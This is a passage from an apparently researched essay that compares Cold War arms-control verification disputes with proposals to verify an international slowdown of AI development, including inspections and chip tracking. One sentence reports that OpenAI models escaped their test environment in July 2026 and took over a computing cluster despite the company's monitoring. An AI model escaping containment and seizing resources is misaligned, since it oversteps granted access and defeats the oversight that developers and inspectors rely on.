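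A rough calculation shows how much difference there was between three inspections and seven. American data by then suggested that 10 to 15 sizeable tremors a year in the Soviet Union would remain unexplained. Suppose there are twelve, two of them are secret tests, and inspectors always recognize a test when they visit the site. If they choose sites at random, three visits have a 45% chance of finding at least one of the tests, and seven have an 85% chance. In the compliance formula, three visits deter a government that would lose at least 1.2 times as much from being caught as it would gain from getting away with it. Seven deter one that would lose only a fifth as much as it would gain. Seven is clearly better, but whether three is enough depends on how tempting secret tests are and how badly exposure would hurt, neither of which seismologists can determine.

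Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how they would work. Khrushchev would not go above three, saying that more would be tantamount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Burr and Montford quote a franker explanation from Khrushchev's memoirs, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

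The dispute over verification is at best a partial explanation for the failure to agree on a comprehensive test ban in 1963, although the history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says it made such a ban impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that April that only an energetic test program in all environments could keep the United States superior in nuclear weapons, an objection that applies to any ban, however well verified. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even if Khrushchev had agreed to the number of inspections Washington wanted.

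The treaty that the three governments signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, but not underground. It contained no verification system because everyone assumed that national technical means would be enough. The Joint Chiefs required an extensive program of underground tests in return for their support. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

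### What happened when the tools improved

Seismologists solved most of the problem within a few years. The first-movement method had proved unreliable because background noise often hides which way the ground moves first. In the early 1960s they found a better method, which compares the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. When an earthquake and an explosion produce interior waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network of 170 posts.

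If verification had been the only obstacle, a comprehensive test ban could have followed around 1970, but none opened for signature until 1996. Doubts about detecting tests can therefore explain only roughly the first ten years of delay, and the U-2 incident, the Berlin crisis and opposition from the Joint Chiefs also contributed in those years. The standard for verification may have risen in the meantime because smaller explosions had become a concern, but a state using verification as a veto would also keep raising the standard.

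### The Threshold Test Ban

The next agreement shows more clearly how governments can use technical doubts. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how that limit was chosen. The director of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 overnight because the defense secretary insisted. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

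The treaty took effect in practice in 1976, but the Senate did not approve it until September 1990, and it entered into force that December. Some of the delay had nothing to do with doubts about verification. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that senators would attach conditions to the smaller treaty that would block the larger one. The Reagan administration then argued that it could not tell whether Soviet tests stayed under the limit.

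The question was how accurately seismologists could measure the size of the tests, since nobody doubted that they could detect them. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates explosions almost anywhere else. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. Estimates for the Soviet test sites needed a similar downward correction. In 1977 an Air Force panel agreed, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, some legal tests appeared to exceed the limit, and through the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

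In 1974 American officials put the measurement error at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this adequate. In 1987 a Pentagon witness told Congress that with the same error, a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that this is a poor guide to whether cheating would be worthwhile. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of looking legal, and about the same chance of looking like 600. By the same arithmetic, a 200-kiloton test would look legal about one time in five, but the chance of five such tests all looking legal is less than one in 2,000. The Pentagon did have one reasonable point, which was that newer Soviet warheads were smaller, so 300-kiloton tests would have been more useful than in 1974. Still, the Pentagon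 was objecting to an error that earlier administrations had accepted, even though the instruments had become no worse.

The United States could have reduced the uncertainty. Combining three independent measurements, each with an error of a factor of two, reduces the error to a factor of about 1.5. Under the treaty, the two countries would also exchange data on past tests so that each could calibrate its formula, but only after ratification. Not ratifying because of the uncertainty therefore prolonged it. In 1987 members of Congress proposed installing 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials seemed willing. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

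It wanted to use a method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, the shock wave crushes it, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the size of the explosion. This works only if the other country says in advance where it will test, so it cannot detect secret tests under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, explained in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because the more time negotiators wasted on CORRTEX, the easier it would be to "stave off demands for the more constraining comprehensive test ban".

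That is probably the closest thing to an admission that historians will find. Gaffney was describing other people's thinking, and van der Vink and Paine were not neutral, since both worked for organizations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But unnamed White House officials told *Scientific American* much the same thing that year.

In 1988 the two countries measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment. CORRTEX measurements put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140, the yield the Americans had planned. Both results were within the normal margin of error. The experiment helped negotiators finish new inspection rules. When the first Bush administration submitted the treaty to the Senate, it said it would need an undefined period of experience with these rules before it could consider any further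 limits. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

### The treaty of 1996

While governments argued, seismologists from many countries met in Geneva from 1976 as the Group of Scientific Experts and spent two decades developing and testing a worldwide monitoring system. When negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in 1994, most of the design was ready, and the talks took less than three years. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, though he warns that there won't be two decades to do the same for AI.

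But an existing verification design did not start the negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) gives much of the credit to a protest movement in Kazakhstan, which helped close the main Soviet test site in 1991. Moscow stopped testing for a year, and the US Congress then halted American tests against President Bush's wishes. These were changes in what governments wanted or what their citizens and legislatures would let them do.

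The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because all 44 states it names must ratify it first. Eight never have, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. When the US Senate voted the treaty down by 51 to 48 in 1999, senators objected that the monitoring network was unfinished and that nobody yet knew whether old warheads would stay reliable without tests. The network is now more than 90% complete, and the directors of the American weapons laboratories say they don't need tests. The Senate has not voted again, and in 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would not ask for another vote, without giving a reason.

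Some doubts about verification remain. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes State Department findings, under both Trump and Biden, that Russia has carried out experiments that released some nuclear energy. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, answers that the monitoring network can detect any test large enough to matter militarily. These claims can both be true, in which case the dispute is over whether very small tests matter. Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites would help settle what Russia is doing, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. Refusing the treaty because of these doubts therefore blocks the best way to resolve them, as with the data exchange of 1974.

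### Two refusals by the second Bush administration

In the 1990s, negotiators tried to give the Biological Weapons Convention the inspection system it lacked. Their draft protocol would have required countries to declare their main biological facilities and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not make violations easier to detect and would put biodefense work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

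The first objection was reasonable, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. But the United States stayed in the convention without waiting for a better way to check it, even though the treaty had no inspectors and the Soviet program had shown what that could lead to. Doubts about verification blocked the verification protocol here, while the limit itself stayed in place. Daley adds that the protocol also failed because of ordinary disputes, including one over export controls.

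Three years later the administration came to a similar conclusion about a treaty to end production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. American presidents since Eisenhower had sought one, according to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010), and in 1995 governments had agreed to negotiate a version that was "effectively verifiable". In July 2004 the United States announced that such a treaty could not be effectively verified. It said that inspections thorough enough to work would be too expensive and would expose too many military secrets, and that even then Washington would not be confident of catching violations.

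The administration still said it wanted the treaty, and in 2006 it proposed a text that relied on national technical means. Other governments insisted on inspections, so the finding added a new dispute. But the talks had been stuck before 2004, and they stayed stuck after President Obama dropped the finding in 2009, because Pakistan, which feared being left with a smaller stockpile than India, refused to let them begin. The dispute over verification at most delayed a treaty that others were already blocking, though someone who looked only at the American announcement would think it had stopped the treaty.

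### When the other side said yes

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the strongest case against treating every demand for verification as an excuse. The missiles it covered were carried on trucks that could move at night, so satellites alone could not track them. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and many people assumed that American hardliners had made the demand because they expected that response.

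The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) reports that the United States again proposed inspections at "any time and place" in March 1987, and that Soviet negotiators surprised the Americans by accepting. Once American officials had to consider Soviet inspectors walking around American weapons plants, they decided that they could not accept their own proposal. Later that year *Time* reported that American negotiators had eased their demands, and called the reversal extraordinary for Reagan, who had always insisted on the strictest possible checks.

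The deal survived, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed it that December. Each side got inspections of declared bases and a permanent watch on one missile factory, where the x-ray machine described earlier stood, instead of access everywhere. A participant quoted in ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) called the program the most stringent ever but "obviously not perfect". Inspections were to last 13 years because experts thought any hidden missiles would be nearly obsolete by then. According to Brookings (2016), the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years.

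The American demand for verification was probably partly a bluff and partly sincere. When Moscow accepted it, enough American officials wanted a treaty that Washington settled for weaker verification. According to the State Department's history, *Milestones*, talks also stalled when the Soviet Union insisted that Reagan first give up his plans for missile defense.

### Who decides what is adequate

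Nancy Gallagher, a University of Maryland researcher who ran the American government's test-ban task force in 2000 and 2001, has written a history of these negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. On her account, as Daley presents it, instruments can narrow the range of reasonable opinion about whether verification is adequate, but politicians, generals and officials settle the question within that range by bargaining, and the result lasts as long as the coalition behind it. According to the bookseller Mighty Ape's description of her book, such disputes are only ever "provisionally resolved". The factor-of-two error fits this account well, since it was judged adequate under Nixon and inadequate under Reagan.

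*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, according to how many checks each has, how deep they go and whether they happen automatically. The INF Treaty scores about 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19, although biological weapons can be at least as dangerous as the missiles the INF Treaty banned. On average, treaties on more dangerous weapons score only 14 points higher than the rest, and Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. They did the work at a two-day research event and chose the weights themselves, so the exact scores don't mean much.

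Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the main obstacle to a deal is the security risk that inspections create. Inspections have to show whether a state is cheating without revealing so much that the other side could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. In their model, the first requirement sets a minimum level of access and the second sets a maximum, and a deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections gave away no secrets, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

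They find this trade-off in three different settings. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would reveal how weak it was. The INF talks succeeded once the x-ray machine and the narrower inspections let each side learn about the banned missiles and little else.

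On this view, a government that refuses intrusive inspections may sincerely want the limit. Coe and Vaynman accept that hawks at home make arms control harder, but argue that hawks can do so only because no safe level of access would satisfy them. This fits the test ban less well. By 1970, seismometers outside the Soviet Union could do most of the monitoring without the risk of admitting spies, yet there was no ban for another 26 years. Gallagher's account explains that delay better, though Coe and Vaynman's better explains why Khrushchev refused to allow more than three inspections.

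Daley argues that with AI the two problems would make each other worse. Suppose Washington needs at least 50 units of access, on a scale of 0 to 100, to be confident that China is complying, and Beijing can safely allow 60. They can agree on anything in between. Now both acquire better AI for analyzing data. Washington could then detect cheating with only 45 units, but Beijing has to assume that American analysts will learn much more from whatever they receive, including by analyzing old records with future systems. So Beijing lowers its maximum to 40, and no deal is possible even though the tools have improved. American opponents of a deal then point to the missing data and demand 55, which alarms Beijing even more.

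These numbers are invented, and the loop doesn't have to run this way. If better analysis lowered the minimum faster than the maximum, agreement would become easier, roughly as it did with satellites in the Cold War. That depends on what Daley calls filterability, which means that inspectors can learn whether a country is complying without learning anything else. The inspected country would also need to be able to check for itself what data had left the building. Researchers have limited such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. He also wants critics to test their doubts under rules agreed in advance, which would make it harder to invent a new objection whenever a deal comes close.

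Someone who wants to call AI limits unverifiable can already point to many serious gaps in verification. A violator might disguise training as ordinary use, spread it over many small sites, or do its research on a few chips in a basement. These problems are more than theoretical, so a sincere engineer and a hostile lobbyist could raise almost the same objections. Daley expects some objections to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

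### Does the demand give a state any power?

A government that doesn't want AI limits doesn't need a veto, because a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. The Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that two adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before it matters whether anyone could enforce it. On this view, the demand for verification is an excuse, and critics of the verification-first position are blaming it for a refusal that would have come anyway.

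This is mostly right about governments that are united against a limit but wrong about divided ones, and most governments are divided. American presidents need two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so a third of the senators plus one can stop what the president and most of the country want. Kennedy wanted a comprehensive test ban. Opponents could not forbid him to negotiate, but they could persuade enough senators that the ban was unsafe, and doubts about seismology helped them do it. An argument about verification can therefore help a minority inside a government block a limit.

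The people who judge the verification tools may also dislike the limit. Van der Vink and Paine say this happened in the 1980s, when the institutions responsible for deciding whether nuclear test limits were verifiable opposed further limits. Something similar could happen with AI, because IFP's proposed verification consortium would let the AI industry help decide what the tools must prove. The industry has the expertise, but a limit would restrict its business. Before the INF Treaty, Gorbachev's colleagues concluded that Soviet generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The generals' objections had been an obstacle for years, but they had much less influence once the political leaders stopped believing them.

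A technical excuse is also useful to a united government, because refusing a ban openly can be embarrassing. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and part of the appeal of a halt in testing was that it would improve this reputation. A government can avoid most of the embarrassment by saying it wants a ban as soon as the science allows. The outcome in 1963 is consistent with this. Governments banned atmospheric tests, which everyone could detect and whose fallout frightened voters. They continued testing underground, which produced little fallout and offered a technical excuse. Because the two kinds of test differed in both fallout and the excuse available, it is impossible to say how much the excuse contributed.

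A state needs verification as an excuse only when it is under pressure to accept limits. Trump and Chinese officials have rejected a slowdown for other reasons and haven't needed to mention verification. If the public became much more frightened of AI, or if the companies' own calls for pacing won over Congress, "not until we can verify it" would be a much more comfortable answer than "no". Opponents of a test ban needed decades of delay to finish the weapons they wanted, but if the faster AI forecasts are right, a two-year delay might be enough for a state that wants to avoid limits on AI.

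### Telling an honest doubt from a pretext

Outsiders can see whether a government tries to resolve its doubts about verification, even if they can't know its officials' motives. The Eisenhower and Reagan administrations both said they lacked data. Eisenhower's advisers responded to the bad news of 1959 by recommending about $18 million a year for seismology, which had been receiving $0.7 million. The government spent money on that scale, and seismology became a modern science as a result. The Reagan administration didn't try to get the data it lacked, and turned down the proposal for 12 seismic stations on Soviet territory.

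Honest doubters also tend to change their demands when the evidence changes. Washington asked for fewer inspections in 1962 as estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes fell. This test can mislead, because governments also make concessions for purely diplomatic reasons and may hide the minimum they would accept to help them bargain. A new objection that appears as soon as the last one is answered is more suspicious, as with the first Bush administration's undefined period of experience.

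To judge whether a government's demand for verification is sincere, it helps to ask whether it would accept the same measures on its own territory, though the INF talks show that it may not know until the other side agrees to them. It also helps to check whether the government is equally strict about limits it likes. The United States joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which had no inspectors, and in 2006 proposed a treaty on plutonium and uranium without them. Such exceptions can be sincere, because some cheating is easy to detect and some hardly matters. But a government that makes them should be able to explain why the limit it opposes is different.

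A demand for strict verification can be sincere. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators and keeps complying with agreements long after others have stopped. If that is true, weak evidence of cheating would lead to no response, and someone who wants limits to work has good reason to ask for strong evidence.

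In most real cases, sincere and obstructive motives will be mixed. Kennedy's government included people who wanted a nuclear test ban but worried about cheating, and others who wanted to keep testing and welcomed that worry. The most useful evidence is therefore what a state does after its demand is met. In 1987 the United States reduced its demands and signed the INF Treaty. In 1979 it offered to set up a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, then withdrew the offer after the Soviet Union accepted. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and the United States had stopped exporting that kind of equipment, so the withdrawal was not simply bad faith.

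## Could limits be checked now with inspectors and existing records?

Some researchers argue that inspectors could check a first agreement now by visiting AI companies and reading existing records. A government that demands better tools before it accepts any limit assumes that today's methods are too weak to check even a modest one. If the researchers are right, the government does not need to wait for those tools.

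Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, make this case most directly. They work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and published the article on the website AI Frontiers eight days after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They accept that a determined government could probably deceive the monitoring devices now under development. But those devices are hard to build largely because they have to check a company's work without revealing it, and much of that difficulty disappears if governments let inspectors see the work. MIRI similarly says that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras with today's technology.

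### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja call their method whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would each send inspectors to the other's AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff in offices and data centers, question employees and examine the hardware. They could also read, but not change, the company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of what its chips are doing. They would see roughly what a company's head of information security can see, but they could not run anything.

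Companies already collect most of this material. They log their experiments to track results and chip use, and Choussat and Khoja say most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Nobody could read it all, so AI systems would search it and flag suspicious items for the inspectors.

With this much access, inspectors could enforce narrower limits than a cap on training runs. To restrict automated AI research, they could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether each one is meant to make AI more capable. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and how much compute a company spends on running its own models internally. They could also make sure that people, not AI systems, start training runs and approve releases.

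Limits could also apply to post-training, in which developers teach an already trained model further skills. Inspectors would test the model before and after, and look at which skills the training data targets. The limits might allow training for safety or medicine but not training that makes the model better at everything. Choussat and Khoja think such inspections could support many years of slowdown, giving engineers time to develop better tools.

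Inspectors can check some of these rules by sampling. If a company starts 5% of its training runs without a person's approval, an inspector who checks 60 runs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one unapproved run. This assumes that the records are accurate, and a company whose government wants to cheat has a strong reason to falsify them. But the false records would have to match the chips' power use, the staff's messages and what hundreds of employees say when questioned, so it would probably be easier to do the banned work somewhere else.

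### Looking for undeclared projects

To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would first have the leading chipmakers hand over detailed records of the chips they have made and sold. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips in declared data centers. Suppose the records show a million chips delivered to one country. Inspectors count 940,000 in declared sites and see proof that another 20,000 were destroyed, which leaves 40,000 missing. At the speed of the chips in the earlier examples, 40,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 72 days, so even a 4% gap matters. Inspectors would then search satellite images and electricity data for buildings that might house the missing chips.

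Sales records are least useful for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into China. That range is many times wider than the gap in the example. Chinese chipmakers would also have to open their accounts, and American officials would have to trust what those accounts show.

Still, smuggled chips must be plugged in to be useful, and many are probably in ordinary commercial data centers that inspectors would visit anyway. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find hidden sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. IFP agrees that intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the work of confirming compliance if governments made a deal before better tools were ready.

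### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 combines similar methods with much stricter limits. An Executive Council would run it, with the United States and China as its first members. Its main provisions cover four things:

- Each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared data centers. Owners keep their chips, and inspectors track new ones from the factory to the data center.
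- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations, or post-training above 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers submit their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Inspectors, cameras and power measurements confirm that the chips are doing only permitted work, such as running existing models. If the inspectors can't be sure, the operator has to switch the chips off.
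- Countries ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. Inspectors interview researchers and work inside the riskiest organizations, and other countries offer asylum to whistleblowers.

These limits are low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-V3 again. That model was close to the best of mid-2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The 16-chip rule follows from the training limit, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would need little more than a day.

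If a country suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council has to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 that could approve inspections by majority vote. The veto probably makes the treaty easier for both powers to accept, but it weakens the provision on secret sites.

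In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied verification in 33 treaties and found that states tend not to use their right to a challenge inspection when a great power protects the violator. The researchers suggest that unusual compute readings should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### The rollout phases

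Under the timetable accompanying the draft for finding chips, authorities start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters that the treaty covers may take two years, although the treaty text gives countries only 120 days. Starting with the largest sites makes sense because they hold most of the chips and could break the limit fastest. But a cluster of 5,000 chips, which authorities might not reach until day 10, could finish a forbidden run in under two and a half days.

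Scher and colleagues also describe a slower political path to the treaty and beyond:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that rules out some uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids. Research on verification begins.
2. The two governments set up secure channels, give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce major training runs in advance.
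3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The treaty's measures take effect.
5. Researchers use the extra time to work on AI safety, and governments prepare for the social effects of superintelligence.
6. Countries put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely.

The draft presents this path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, though a later MIRI post refers to "our recommended rollout phases". The limits begin in the fourth stage, after both countries have tested the checks in the third. So even people who think existing methods are good enough expect governments to test them before relying on them.

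### What "technically sufficient" assumes

Scher and colleagues judge that the treaty would be "technically sufficient" if governments adopted it immediately, but they say that the political will is missing and that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. They also list drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead and possible leaks of sensitive information. In the earlier version, the drafters say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that their numbers are guesses.

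The judgement also depends on what existing models can do. The treaty mainly prevents training, because inspectors can confirm that nobody is training a new model much more easily than they can monitor how existing models are used. Preventing training is enough only if existing models are fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. They warned that if developers trained models that could, a treaty would also have to control how people use them, which would require more invasive checks.

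Models have improved a great deal since then. According to IFP, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown almost fivefold in the 16 months to December 2026. Anthropic has also reported that its models quickly became good at open-ended problems that its technical staff work on. A treaty adopted now would therefore probably need the more invasive checks, so the favorable judgement of November 2025 no longer fully applies.

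### Would governments let a rival's inspectors in?

Both proposals depend on governments admitting foreign inspectors, which is hardest where a company also works with the military. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI was working to build closer ties between the company and military and intelligence officials. IFP wants the National Security Agency, which handles American electronic spying, to help AI companies with security and track foreign attempts to steal from them. A Chinese inspector who could read a company's internal messages might learn what the agency had told the company.

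Choussat and Khoja reply that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted nuclear warheads. But counting warheads doesn't show anyone how to build one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Those inspectors could not move freely around the factory or see the designers' files, and whole-lab inspection would give inspectors both kinds of access. In the INF talks, American officials had resisted letting Soviet inspectors move freely around American weapons plants.

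In comments on a LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader wrote that classified sites would stay closed to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in an important technology. Another replied that other states could punish a country for keeping inspectors out, even by destroying the site, as they have done with nuclear enrichment plants. But states have used force this way against much weaker countries, such as Iran. If the United States or China attacked the other's data centers, it would risk war with a nuclear power.

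Scher and colleagues suggest a compromise for sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. They admit that some countries might find this unfair. The compromise also relies on automated monitoring that a government can't defeat, which engineers have not finished developing. Using it at military sites would therefore mean waiting for better tools again.

A quota might work sooner. Each country could keep 2,000 AI chips at closed sites, and the other could use delivery records and the sites' power supply to check that the sites held no more. At the speed in the earlier examples, these chips would need almost four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. They could still run automated researchers, so a quota would protect a limit on training much better than a limit on research. Armed forces might refuse to accept so few chips.

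For now, neither government seems likely to offer any of this. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Chinese experts interviewed for Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) said both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Choussat and Khoja expect attitudes to change quickly if AI causes mass unemployment or a serious security crisis. They think China would have a strong incentive to accept mutual inspections if the United States offered them after slowing its own companies.

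### How much is still secret?

Companies also worry about their trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja argue that companies would lose little, because their secrets already leak and inspectors would mostly see what spies can get anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide chat, and foreign governments can bribe or threaten staff or break into company computers.

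One well-known case only partly supports this. Mulligan said OpenAI told American officials, before releasing its first reasoning model, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later, DeepSeek had caught up. This shows how quickly a secret can lose its value, but it isn't evidence of theft, because DeepSeek's engineers could have worked out the method themselves.

Some secrets also matter more than others. IFP thinks most leading companies in both countries already understand the general science, such as how performance improves with more computation. It considers details of the newest breakthroughs crucial to the American lead, and wants much better protection for model weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inspectors could do most of their work without copying weights, and the MIRI draft forbids them to take data or storage devices out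 of a training facility, though they would still remember what they had read.

An inspector would also learn much more than a spy. A spy usually sees only part of a company's work and may be looking at a decoy, since IFP wants American agencies to mislead industrial spies. An inspector would see nearly everything every day, and a company that planted decoys would be violating the agreement. If rivals now take five months to learn a new method and inspections cut that to a few weeks, the country that is behind gains the most.

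While the limits hold, neither country can make full use of a banned method, which reduces the harm from a leak. If the agreement collapses, the method becomes valuable again at once. So Choussat and Khoja are probably right about methods that are several months old, but they underestimate what the leader would lose by revealing its newest ones. The leader may have to accept that loss to get a deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

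### Following research that AI systems do

Inspectors will have more trouble following research as AI systems do more of it. Suppose a company runs 10,000 automated researchers, and each produces 20 pages of notes and code a day. If an inspector can read 200 pages a day, reading everything would take 1,000 inspectors. AI would have to do most of the reading, and Choussat and Khoja suggest using either the company's own agents or trusted outside systems. But an American inspector in Shenzhen could hardly rely on a Chinese company's AI to report that company's violations. An AI reader that both governments trust is one of the unfinished tools, so whole-lab inspection does need new technology for this task.

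Inspecting the largest jobs first would help, but much of the research that improves AI needs only a few chips, and jobs that small would be far down the list.

A company may not know everything its AI systems are doing. IFP reports that OpenAI's models also took over one of the company's computing clusters when they escaped their test environment in July 2026, and that OpenAI's monitoring and controls failed to prevent this. Inspectors who relied on the same monitoring could also miss things, even at a company that was trying to comply.

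Inspectors would also need to understand the records, and few people can. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical weapons inspectors can still largely use procedures from 1997, but AI changes so much every six to 24 months that officials would have to keep rewriting the procedures for inspecting it.

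Inspectors could more easily enforce rules that only require counting. For example, a treaty could bar each company from using more than 5% of its chips to run automated researchers. Inspectors would need the job records, but they wouldn't have to understand the research. Such a rule would slow automated research, but a company could still use its 5% for its most dangerous project.

### Crude checks and crude limits

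IFP proposes a more selective version of pacing, in which the government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of its existing AI. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

To check such an agreement in another country, inspectors would have to distinguish risky research from other work on the same chips. IFP thinks today's methods are too crude for that, so it warns that pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". For example, the MIRI draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose work inspectors can't verify, so more of the industry would have to stop if inspectors could verify less.

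Existing methods can only confirm a halt, which for IFP is a serious objection to starting with them. IFP expects better AI to speed up economic growth and help find new cures, and it fears that frightened politicians will choose blunt measures such as a ban on new data centers. Amodei, who also opposes a pause, has similar reasons to worry. MIRI wants the most advanced development to stop, so confirming a halt is enough for its purposes. It also thinks people would lose less from a halt than critics fear, since they could keep using existing models and developers could still build specialized AI for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

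Choussat and Khoja argue that today's limits needn't be crude, because inspectors who can see everything can enforce narrow rules. IFP's warning therefore applies mainly to governments that won't allow that much access. With today's methods, a government can have precise limits only if it gives up much of its companies' secrecy. Better tools would ease this tradeoff.

The table applies this to particular limits. It assumes that both governments grant the access in the third column.

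| Limit | How inspectors would check it | What a country has to open | Can they check it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new giant data centers | Satellite images and power data | Nothing | Yes |
| AI chips at declared sites stay off | Visits, cameras and power meters | Data centers | Yes |
| No training runs above 10²⁶ operations at declared sites | Job records, code and interviews | Data centers and company records | Probably |
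| A person approves every training run | Random samples of records | Company records and messages | Yes, but approval may be a formality |
| No hidden clusters | Chip sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers | Chipmakers' accounts and suspected sites | Probably above 10,000 chips, uncertain at 1,000, unlikely below 100 |
| No large training runs at closed military sites | Chip deliveries and power supply | The number of chips | Only if the treaty caps that number |
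| No automated research into more capable AI | Interviews and AI-assisted reading of logs | Almost everything | Not reliably |

Inspectors would need the least access to check the first two limits, but those limits would also stop a lot of harmless work. The last limit covers the research that prompted the July letter, and inspectors could not yet enforce it reliably even with almost complete access.

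## Can limits begin before verification is complete?

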